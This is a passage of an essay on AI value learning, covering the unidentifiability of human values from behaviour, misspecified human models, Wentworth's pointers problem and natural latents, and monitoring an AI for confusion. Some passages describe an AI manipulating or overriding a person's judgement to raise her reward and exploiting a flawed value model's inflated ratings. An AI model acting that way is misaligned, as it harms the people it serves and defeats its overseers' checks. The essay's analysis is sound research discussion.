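It seems needlessly complicated to suppose that someone wants uploads and always acts against her own wishes. Scientists who have to choose between theories that fit the same data usually prefer the simpler one, and an AI could do that too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument has three steps:

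1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it with a very short program, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can get a compatible pair from it by adding a few lines. The planner follows the policy and ignores the reward function, and the reward function is zero.
3. This pair is therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

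The same trick works with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. An AI that preferred simple explanations could therefore conclude that people want nothing, or that they want to do exactly what they do. Even if it found the right pair, it could not tell that pair from its opposite, whose description is only two minus signs longer.

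Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right pair is more complicated than these, but they present this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account of a person. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about the right answer to a puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would not help, because the right pair and its opposite would still be about equally simple.

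The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair is the shortest program, but they would have to know the right pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

### What would break the tie

The theorem applies to an AI that knows only how people behave and assumes nothing about them except that simple explanations are likelier. Armstrong and Mindermann think the AI also needs assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people do what they want more often than the opposite. An AI cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about when a friend is acting against her own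 interests. If the AI asks the woman what she wants, her answer is also behaviour, so the AI still needs a normative assumption, namely that she tends to say what she means.

Examining how a person reasons may also help reveal what they value. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money, and works out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and judges from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same choice. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell them apart by checking whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the parts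 of a brain aren't labelled, so they would also need to know which part of the procedure represents the cards.

If people have a value component, then, their behaviour alone will not reveal what it contains.

Manipulation creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose an AI talks the woman into accepting uploads. She may now want them, or the AI may have overridden her judgement without changing what she wants. Each reading has a compatible pair that predicts her behaviour before and after the conversation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI that tries to maximise her reward has a motive to override her, since someone who isn't fully rational gets less of what she wants than the AI could get for her.

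### Two people who refuse for different reasons

Even an AI that makes sensible assumptions about the planner can infer the wrong values if it does not know what people believe. In an invented example, Ann and Ben can each choose to have an upload replace them. Accepting is worth +10 if the copy is conscious and −10 if it is not, and refusing is worth 0. Ann puts the probability that the copy is conscious at 0.3 and has no other concern, so accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 to her. Ben puts it at 0.9, which would make accepting worth 8, but he values losing his body at −12, so accepting is worth −4 to him too.

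Ann and Ben will refuse equally often under any choice rule that depends only on the difference in value between accepting and refusing. Under one common rule, Boltzmann rationality, people choose better options more often but not always. In one version, the chance of accepting is 1/(1 + e^(−V/2)), where V is the value of accepting. Now suppose new evidence convinces both Ann and Ben that the copy would almost certainly be conscious.

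| | Probability that the copy is conscious | Cost of losing the body | Value of accepting | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, before | 0.3 | 0 | −4 | 12% |
| Ben, before | 0.9 | 12 | −4 | 12% |
| Ann, after | 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 99% |
| Ben, after | 0.99 | 12 | −2.2 | 25% |

An AI that had seen only their earlier choices could not have predicted this, because many other combinations, such as a probability of 0.5 and a cost of 4, would have fitted those choices equally well. If the AI had also known the probability, it could have worked out the cost.

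Economists have a similar problem when they want someone to estimate the probability of an event that also affects how much she values the prize. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) reviews several solutions. In some, the analyst gives the person information and observes how her choices change, which is what distinguished Ann from Ben. In others, the analyst offers her increasing sums of money until they outweigh whatever else she cares about. This second method would be hard to use here because nobody would know whether to pay out on a bet that an upload is conscious.

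To tell Ann from Ben, the AI needs to know what they believe. It also has to assume that people weigh outcomes by how likely they think those outcomes are, and usually choose the option that comes out better. This is much less than a full model of human thought, since the AI does not need to know, for example, whether Ann got her 0.3 from philosophy or from films.

The AI might be able to estimate Ann's considered judgement without modelling how she thinks. If it knew that uploads are almost certainly conscious, it could replace her 0.3 with 0.99 and conclude that she would accept if she knew the facts. This is close to what Wentworth wants, since the AI supplies the facts and the person supplies only the values. This approach should work for the fusion generator, but nobody has the evidence that would justify 0.99 for uploads. What Ann would believe after thinking it over depends on which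 arguments she would find convincing, and the AI has to model her reasoning to predict that.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Whatever planner an AI assumes will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The danger depends on how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred values. For Ben, the distortion is small. If the AI assumes he puts the probability at 0.85 instead of 0.9, it infers a disutility of 11 for losing his body instead of the true 12.

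*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far people can depart from the standard assumptions about human choice before an AI using those assumptions infers the wrong values. An AI that assumes people always choose optimally has no guarantee of inferring their values correctly if they depart from this in any way. Another standard assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people make mistakes but choose better options more often. An AI that assumes this will still correctly infer which actions are best for someone as long as she takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern her mistakes follow. But it may misjudge how she ranks the alternatives.

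In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the AI is even slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about how likely she thinks each outcome of her actions is, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5. At 0.5, the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

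Suppose someone is offered an upload and thinks the copy has a 50% chance of being conscious. If she values the upload at +10 if the copy is conscious and −10 if it isn't, the expected value is zero. It is also zero if the values are +10,000 and −10,000, so we can't tell from her choices how much is at stake for her. If the probability rises to 51%, accepting is worth 0.2 with the small stakes and 200 with the large ones. An AI that gets the probability wrong by one percentage point could therefore miss something that outweighs everything else she cares about.

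Ben's case avoided this because the example fixed the stakes at 10 and left the AI only one number to find. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions in a similar way might avoid their negative results. But the remaining functions must include the true one, which is hardest to ensure when a person may care about something nobody has thought of.

They also report that an AI can be completely wrong about how randomly people choose and still infer their ranking of policies correctly, because the error makes all the inferred values too large or too small by the same factor. This does not hold if the AI takes some of the values as given. Suppose it is told that Ben's stakes are 10 but assumes his choices are four times as sensitive to value as they are. It will infer from his 12 per cent chance of accepting that accepting has a value of −1 to him and that losing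 his body has a value of −9. It will then wrongly predict that he will probably accept once he is convinced that the copy is conscious.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small bias can cause a very large error, but their proof needs a bias that affects exactly the actions the AI happened to observe. Under a condition they consider natural, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average difference between how the person acts and how the AI assumes she acts, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The condition is roughly that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes even more rewarding. They admit that the condition fails in some simple cases.

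Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear how often the condition holds, and that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Two reward functions can be close in this sense and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Hong and colleagues' result is about how accurately an AI can infer values once it has a way to choose among reward functions that fit equally well. The result probably describes ordinary errors better than the worst-case theorems do, but the kind of error matters as well as its size. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating short-sighted and otherwise biased people as merely noisy harmed the inference more than the biases themselves did.

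The discussion so far is about inferring values in the environment where the AI observed the person, but an unfamiliar case is a different environment. Skalse and Abate (2022) show that, even if they are exactly right, none of the standard assumptions about how people choose guarantees that the inferred reward function will still identify the best policies when actions have different consequences.

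Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof from 2022 that the inferred rewards will transfer if the environments differ in the right way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such guarantees to people who are slightly mistaken about what they are trying to achieve. It excludes people who never choose at random. This matters because if Ann refused every time, the AI would learn that accepting is worth less than 0 to her, but not that it is worth −4. The main difficulty with uploads is that nobody has observed people in an environment that contains one.

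An AI that cannot infer a single answer could still work out a range of possible answers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses this approach to predict which actions an AI system might take, given uncertainty about its world-model. An AI that could not tell Ann from Ben could report that the person might accept or refuse after learning more, and ask them how likely they think it is that the copy would be conscious. The AI would also have to allow for people changing while it observes them. Many methods assume that a person's policy stays the same, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption.

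### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks the value generalisation problem is easier than it looks because people's values explain one another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he can infer that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin probably values things like his health.

His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ).

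The first term, *r*(*o*), is the intrinsic value of *o*, or how much the person cares about it for its own sake. The impact terms represent the difference she expects *o* to make to other things she cares about. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 0.4 without a vaccination and 0.1 with one. Her expected value is then −4 without the vaccination and −1 with it, so the vaccination is worth 3 to her, although she gives it no intrinsic value. If she believed she was immune to flu, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

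De Font-Reaulx would combine this formula with Bayesian theory of mind, a model from psychology. The AI considers various combinations of beliefs and values and assigns each a starting probability. It multiplies this by the probability that someone with those beliefs and values would act as the person did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a stranger refuses an upload, and the AI starts by assigning equal probabilities to her being like Ann and being like Ben. Her refusal does not change these probabilities, because Ann and Ben would each refuse 88 per cent of the time. She then says that she would not swap a sound knee for a better artificial one. If 80 per cent of people like Ben would say this and only 20 per cent of people like Ann, the probability that she is like Ben rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which also changes the AI's estimate of how she views uploads.

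This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because de Font-Reaulx assumes that people's values fit together in a roughly rational way. Someone with reversed values and a reversed planner would also get vaccinated. But his assumption is a plausible example of the kind of assumption they thought was missing, and it lets an AI infer much more from the evidence it has. It also explains why an AI could be sure that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, because the catastrophe would destroy many things they are already known to value.

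The method should work for some questions about uploads. If a woman wants above all to finish her life's work and believes that an upload could finish it, the AI can infer one reason for her to accept. But the formula needs her beliefs as well as her values, and she may have to think a good deal before she has any beliefs about uploads.

The intrinsic term is also hard to infer. Suppose Cara becomes convinced that the copy would be conscious and does not mind losing her body. Her known values suggest that accepting is worth 9.8 to her, as it was to Ann. Then she pictures someone else with all her memories and finds that she hates the idea. If this concern has a value of −15, accepting is worth −5.2. The formula can include this number, but the AI could not have inferred it from her other values. De Font-Reaulx could reply that the concern must come from something older, such as her wish for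 privacy, and that a fuller picture of her values would have predicted it. That may often be true. But the chain of reasons has to end in things that people care about for their own sake, and some of these may never have affected their earlier choices.

There may not even be a definite number to infer. The blog post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* considers someone who has never thought about liposuction. He might oppose it if the first description he heard began "lazy people can cheat by", and favour it if the description began "efficient people can optimise by". Someone who had never heard of uploads might be just as easy to sway.

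People also do not always give up a value when they lose the belief that supported it. The same post describes a hypothetical man who thinks that eating pigs is acceptable because they have no souls, and that liposuction is wrong because it defiles the human form, which does have a soul. If he stops believing in souls, he might decide that the ability to suffer is what matters, and give up pork. He might decide that nothing can defile the body, and accept every kind of enhancement. Or he might keep both rules and call them traditional. In de Font-Reaulx's model, a value that depended entirely on the belief in souls should disappear with that belief. Someone who rejects uploads because they have no souls could also respond in any of these ways if she stopped believing in souls, and her earlier values may not show which.

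The post's solution is for the AI to consider many futures in which the person thinks about the question without undue influence, and to average the views she reaches. The post leaves open what counts as undue influence, and calls this a critical problem. The AI would again need a model of how she reasons to predict her view in each future.

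## Describing a new case to a value component

Suppose people do have a value component and an AI has a perfect copy of it. When the visitor asks for permission to make uploads, the AI still has to describe an upload in terms the copy can take as input. Wentworth expected these terms to be natural abstractions, concepts that people and machines would both form. In an earlier account of what he calls the pointers problem, he explained why an AI needs shared terms of some kind.

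### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from different possible worlds for him to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The AI hasn't yet learned that this matters to him, so it doesn't draw his attention to it, and he ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. If he sees a few mass graves, he probably sees them in pictures of news broadcasts, and he ranks those worlds low. The AI may then infer that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

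This AI has learned how Wentworth judges a world from pictures of it, but he cares about the world itself. If someone he knew went missing ten years ago, he may want that person to be living happily even though he will never find out. His values depend on latent variables, the things that his world-model infers. More pictures would not solve the problem, because two worlds can look the same but differ in ways that matter to him.

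These variables belong to his world-model. An AI that knew more than he does might try to act on them directly, but its own world-model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and it is unclear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts. An AI would face the same difficulty with someone who turns the visitor away because an upload would have no soul.

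If the AI uses the person's world-model, it will make her mistakes about what a plan would lead to. If it uses its own, some of the things she values may not be defined in it. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results, but she cannot foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into her world-model. Wentworth suggests that genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world-model.

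Wentworth compares the AI to a system that has to imitate grep, a standard program that searches text, without having any text or any way of accepting it. Such a system could not begin, because grep operates on text. Similarly, a value component takes in descriptions and returns valuations, so an AI that cannot produce the right kind of description cannot specify what it is trying to learn.

Researchers have written the missing translation as a function φ, which takes a possible history ω in the AI's world-model and returns probabilities over histories in the person's. The AI then values ω at

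*U*_AI(ω) = E[*U*_H(φ(ω))],

the average value that the person would give to the translations. Suppose φ translates "upload" as "person" with probability 0.6 and as "program" with probability 0.4. If a woman values the deletion of a person at −100 and the deletion of a program at 0, deleting an upload comes out at −60. Nearly everything here depends on the 0.6, and her value component had no part in choosing it.

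### Natural abstractions as a shared vocabulary

Trees are an easier case than ghosts. You can learn something about other trees by looking at one, so a concept of trees helps anyone make predictions, including an alien or a machine. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth breaks his natural abstraction hypothesis into the claims that many kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people use, and that they consist mostly of information that matters at a distance.

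The claim about distance is meant to explain the convergence. Noise soon wipes out most of the detail in any small region, such as the motion of each air molecule. Wentworth proved in his telephone theorem that, in a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information that still matters far away is information that survives each step almost perfectly. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but about six numbers are enough to describe where it is and which way it points.

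A natural abstraction doesn't have to be an object. In the 2022 exchange, Byrnes doubted that anyone could describe honesty or daytime in terms of objects located in space, and Wentworth used daytime as an example. If you measure bright light outside your house, you can be fairly confident that it is also bright outside the office. Measurements in many places carry the same information, and "daytime" is our name for it. A variable for daytime would help a machine predict light levels even if its goals had nothing to do with sunshine.

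If people's values concern abstractions like these, an AI has far fewer possible values to consider. Wentworth cares about trees, windows and his trousers, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. He notes that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. He estimates that a learner with no prior idea of what sorts of things have names would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. This is good evidence that people start with similar expectations about what words refer to. It is weaker evidence that machines would share those expectations, because the baby and the parent who teaches her have similar brains.

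Wentworth acknowledges that a system can behave well without natural abstractions. It could scramble its inputs and unscramble its outputs, so that its internal states look like noise. He expects minds to converge on natural abstractions because the processes that produce minds, such as evolution and machine learning, favour strategies that still work when the details change. In 2022 his mathematics did not yet cover agents.

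Wentworth's desert-dweller illustrates how the shared vocabulary could grow, since she can learn the concept of snow once she encounters it. But she can do this without changing the concepts she already has, whereas an upload would require her to decide whether her existing concept of a person applies to it. She could understand how an upload works as well as she understands snow and still not know whether it is a person.

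### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

The current formal version of the idea comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They ask when Alice can be sure that a latent variable in her world-model is a function of the latent variables in Bob's, whatever concepts Bob happens to use. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world that both of them observe, such as the light at the house and the light at the office. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has latent variables that fully explain how the two are connected. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

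- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Daytime roughly meets both. You can tell from either light reading whether it is day, and once you know that, you learn little more about the office from the reading at the house, apart from the weather they share. Temperature is a cleaner example. You can find the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one. The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, but not over two single rolls, because you can learn very little about the bias from one roll.

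Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λ is a natural latent. The proof is short:

1. Bob's latent variable explains the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so any information that they share must also be in his variable.
2. If Λ is natural, Alice can read it off *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. It is therefore information that they share, and Bob's variable determines it.
3. In the other direction, Bob is free to use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by hearing *X*₁ again. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so *X*₁ must determine Λ.
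4. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine Λ too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results usually agree, but may not if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who saw only the second batch would have about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

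This improves on hoping that minds will share concepts, because it identifies which concepts are safe to use. But natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each fix the value of some common quantity and are otherwise unrelated. Alice and Bob must also agree in their predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they may disagree about other things. A person and a much more capable AI might agree about the light at the office, but are less likely to agree about what a society of uploads would be like.

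Even perfect agreement would leave a problem with the word "person". Every human mind you have met came with a living human body, so in your experience a variable for the presence of a mind always matches one for the presence of a living human body. Because each determines the other, they are mathematically the same latent variable. Once uploads exist, they are different variables. An AI might be able to translate both without error, and you might understand both perfectly, but the theorem does not determine which of them you will go on calling a person. Wentworth and Lorell note that even where natural latents exist, the two sides still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

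### From gases and dogs to friendship and consciousness

Wentworth's research strategy, which he regularly sets out in *The Plan*, depends on this work. In the 2023 version, he hopes that researchers will come to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts, find a good target among them, and redirect the AI's search towards it. According to the 2025 update, work on natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024. The update proposes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, since natural abstractions should be found there if anywhere. That is a sensible place to start, but success there would not show that the mathematics also works for the things people value most.

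*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), by a researcher who had recently begun studying natural latents, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate about AI and human values concerns such concepts. The researcher also finds the links between the mathematics and the examples too loose, and lists concepts to work through more carefully. The list begins with balls and oranges, continues with dogs, and ends with monogamy and consciousness, leaving verbs, adjectives and relationships between concepts for later. As of June 2026 it was a list of work to do. It placed consciousness, which matters so much to the visitor's request, among the concepts with the least direct connection to states of matter.

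Readers suggested further hard cases. One reader pointed out that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look very different but can all seat one person, so a mind with no use for sitting might never form the concept of a chair. Another reader proposed honesty. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, yet we would hardly call the person who set it dishonest, probably because we don't think of ants as something we communicate with. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might think of people the same way.

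A commenter who appears to be Byrnes replied that "honesty" has a judgement built into it, as do "pest", "contamination" and "flourishing". People hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest partly because they think ambushes are sometimes right. "Person" may be another such word, since someone who calls an upload a person is partly saying how others should treat it. If so, an AI that looked only for patterns in the world would miss part of the word's meaning.

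Byrnes has also considered matching an AI's world-model directly against one that people can read, such as Cyc, a large hand-built collection of common-sense concepts. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with each model lacking some of the other's concepts. He is slightly hopeful because a program can learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences, which suggests that the internal structure of two world-models may reveal which parts correspond.

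### Extending a concept by what one values

The AI safety communicator Robert Miles posted a more general objection, *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, after conversations with Alex Flint, Wentworth and Adam Shimi. It concerns a proposal called eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to have an AI answer factual questions about its plans truthfully so that people can judge the plans for themselves. The training examples would include questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, but not whether to go ahead with a plan. In this way, programmers hope to teach the AI human concepts without having to teach it human values. Miles argues that this will fail in very strange cases:

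1. When people meet a sufficiently new situation, they revise their concepts.
2. How they revise them depends partly on what they value.
3. Examples that contain only value-neutral questions don't show what people value.
4. So an AI trained on such examples could learn people's present concepts perfectly and still not know how they would extend them.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Suppose two brothers have always agreed about who is a person. One is dying and hopes to survive as an upload, while the other expects uploads to take his job. Even if they learn the same facts and neither makes a factual mistake, the dying brother may call uploads people and the other may call them software. No list of value-neutral questions about the people they already know would have revealed this difference. The example makes the second step plausible for "person", but many extensions don't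 depend on values. Nobody needs to consult their values to decide that a car in a new colour is still a car. The post offers an argument rather than a proof, though it mentions that Flint was working towards proving some related claims.

Wentworth's best reply is that his AI would have a value component as well as a set of concepts. The AI could describe an upload to the value component without deciding whether the upload is a person. It could specify that the upload runs on a computer, remembers Dave's childhood, has no body, and says "that hurts" when Dave would have said it. People who disagree about whether to call the upload a person could still agree on each of these facts. If the brothers' values influence how they extend the word "person", those values can also influence the valuation that each brother's component returns, without any need for the word.

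This reply answers Miles's argument as stated, but it makes the component's task harder. The dying brother cares about people but may not care about any item on the list until he has thought about what the items mean together. If the component does that thinking for him, it contains much of the reasoning Wentworth hoped to leave out, and if it doesn't, it returns something like a first reaction. Its answer may also depend on which facts the AI mentions first, as with the two descriptions of liposuction.

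Programmers could instead choose the vocabulary in advance. A participant in the 2022 discussion favoured building an AI whose world-model must consist of objects in three-dimensional space, so that programmers could state goals directly in those terms. Such an AI would not confuse happiness with pictures of happy people. But the participant conceded that it would probably not count uploads as people unless someone explicitly programmed it to, in which case the programmers would have answered the visitor's question for everyone.

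### Searching for whatever gets the highest rating

An interface could work well on every case people have thought to test and still fail once an AI uses it to choose plans. Suppose the value component wrongly gives a huge rating to one plan in every million and judges all the others correctly. A person who considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across a misjudged one. An AI that searches through ten million plans will almost certainly find at least one, and it will choose a misjudged plan because the rating is so high. A more capable AI searches through more plans, so it is more likely to go wrong with the same component.

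In Wentworth's genocide example, an AI that looks for the worlds he ranks highest will favour anything that biases his ranking upwards, including a lack of news coverage. Byrnes makes a similar point about the AI that wants human flourishing. Its concept of flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, and no possible future matches them all perfectly. The closest match might be an endless, modified game of *The Sims* with no real people in it, or a society that the AI prevents from ever changing. Byrnes adds that the future might also turn out very well, and that he finds it hard to tell.

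Uploads would give such a search many more options. A component that had learned to judge people's welfare from their faces and voices might give its highest rating to billions of uploads edited to report constant joy. That rating could be wrong because the uploads feel nothing, or because people would not want such a world even if they did feel something. A person might notice that something was wrong with the plan, but the component would also have to detect it, without having been trained on a similar case.

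### Updating the component or freezing it

Programmers could try to correct the component each time it misjudged a case. They would then face the dilemma in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* of whether to keep training an AI's gut reactions on new labels or stop at some point.

If the corrections continue, Goodhart's law becomes a problem, because a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. The labels might come from people who talk to an upload and report whether it seems to be doing well. A company that sold uploads could design them to charm these people, and an AI whose plans depended on the labels would have a similar motive. Each correction would make the component a better predictor of the labels and possibly a worse guide to the welfare of uploads.

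If training stops, the value component stays the same, but its inputs change. Suppose the component responds to the AI's variable for "person", and every person had a body when training ended. As the AI learns more, the variable might widen to include chatbots or narrow to exclude uploads. The component would then apply its old valuation to a different set of beings. Some changes to a world-model are less disruptive. Byrnes quotes a remark by Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, that someone who stops believing in God still has a world of people and inanimate matter much like the old one. A world-model made of microscopic particles would be far less familiar.

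Natural latents could make it safer to freeze the component. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use them to ensure that a concept survives a change of theory, as Newton's account of gravity survives as an approximation within general relativity. They prove that any new theory that makes the same predictions about two parts of the world, and fully explains the connection between them, must determine the old natural latent. A component whose inputs were all natural latents could therefore keep working as the AI's understanding of physics improved. The theorem would not cover a term such as "person" once minds and living bodies were no longer found together, because the old predictions would no longer hold.

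Byrnes describes a related dilemma about an AI's values as a whole. If programmers don't lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they cannot tell what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, they prevent moral progress and may build something brittle. He found both options in each dilemma so unacceptable that he kept switching between them. He now leans against locking values in, just as he leans towards continued updating, and he expects an AI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. This is reassuring only if those values are already good when the AI starts protecting them.

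### Noticing that a case does not fit

Perhaps the AI doesn't need to judge every case, as long as it can recognise those it isn't equipped to judge. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that it could do this. A fairly simple program could monitor an AI that thinks as people do for signs of trouble. The AI's learned judgements might become uncertain, or judgements that normally agree might diverge. Its expectation of reward might swing back and forth as it considered different aspects of one plan, much as a person feels torn. Its world-model might also settle on an interpretation to which it had assigned a very low probability, which would suggest confusion.

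Byrnes thinks detecting confusion is easier than deciding what to do next, because the monitor can recognise confusion without knowing what the AI is confused about. Resolving the confusion requires understanding the case. But the monitor would catch only confusion. If φ translated "upload" as "program" with probability 0.99, the AI might show none of these signs and would delete uploads without hesitation. The pictures of the world with the hidden genocide also looked ordinary.

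When the alarm does go off, the AI could refrain from acting. Byrnes points out that an AI too uncertain to do anything is useless but usually harmless, unless it is in charge of something that needs urgent action, such as a burning aeroplane. He worries more that if this happened too often, the programmers would probably make the AI less and less cautious until it became useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough. In the case of uploads, it is also unclear what refraining means. The AI can turn the visitor away, but a dying person might then lose her only chance of survival. Once a million uploads are running, the AI might have to choose between paying for their electricity and switching them off, and either choice would settle the question.

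The AI could also stop and ask people. An image classifier can do this easily by showing someone the picture that confused it. An AI's thoughts about an unfamiliar plan may be much harder to show. People explain difficult things to each other by using their whole intelligence to work out what the listener already understands and choose words accordingly. Byrnes is not sure a simple program could do this.

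An AI that wanted to ask could use its intelligence to explain the case well. But the wish to ask is itself a learned concept that the AI would have to extend to new situations. Byrnes wonders what the AI would do if its supervisor were drunk, confused or dead, or if the AI asked a leading question. Programmers had hoped asking would protect them if the AI's goals were slightly wrong, but this protection would depend on those same goals. According to Byrnes, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI that wants to help would keep correcting itself in a direction people like. Byrnes doubts this, because the AI's idea of what it means for someone to want something might drift.

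### Working from predicted behaviour

Christiano preferred to avoid translation. An AI can predict what a person would say or do and act on the prediction without trying to extract that person's values from it. When the visitor calls, the AI might predict what you would tell her after a month of reading and a long talk with her, and then give her that answer. Both you and the AI can observe your answer. The AI does not need to find the variable in its world-model that corresponds to your concept of a person, because the prediction already includes any effect the concept has on your answer.

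He also took this approach because he suspected that finding someone's values is an ill-posed task, even for an AI that knows everything about their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem later supported this suspicion. The ways he knew of avoiding the task relied on human behaviour, and they also avoided translating concepts. He pointed out that predictions can reflect preferences that nobody knows how to define. For example, people value their autonomy and usually don't want to lock in the goals they have today. An AI that predicted their choices well would predict that they would refuse, without needing a definition of autonomy.

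In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth agrees that an AI that purely imitates people avoids the problem he describes, but he expects it to share people's shortcomings, especially those of groups. Christiano accepted a version of this drawback. He thought imitation would work well only if people could come to understand the world as well as the AI does. The inventor of the fusion generator did not understand what others could do with it, so an accurate prediction of his answer would have been "yes". The AI could imagine telling him about the bomb. But if it searched for the explanation most likely to win his approval, it would exploit his mistakes just as a planner exploits the mistakes of a value component.

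This approach also gives up what Wentworth wanted from a value component, because the AI has to model all the reasoning behind your answer. It would have to model that reasoning for a kind of decision nobody has made, since no one has yet spent a month deciding what to do about a real upload. Christiano was pessimistic about finding concepts that carry over reliably between very different domains, and expected mostly bad news unless AI research first made significant conceptual progress.

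## Experiments with algorithms that model the person's reasoning

An AI that takes Christiano's approach has to predict where a person's reasoning will lead her. Researchers have built small programs that do part of this by inferring what someone values together with something else about her, such as a false belief, a weakness for temptation or an obstacle she failed to notice. In simulations, these programs have often inferred values better than programs that assume people are rational or merely careless. But none of the experiments tested them on anything as unfamiliar as an upload.

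### Doughnuts, temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) imagined a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A program that models people as choosing well except for random mistakes has to treat either the route or the doughnut as a mistake. Evans and colleagues' program allowed for the possibility that Alice wanted to eat at the cafe and gave in to temptation.

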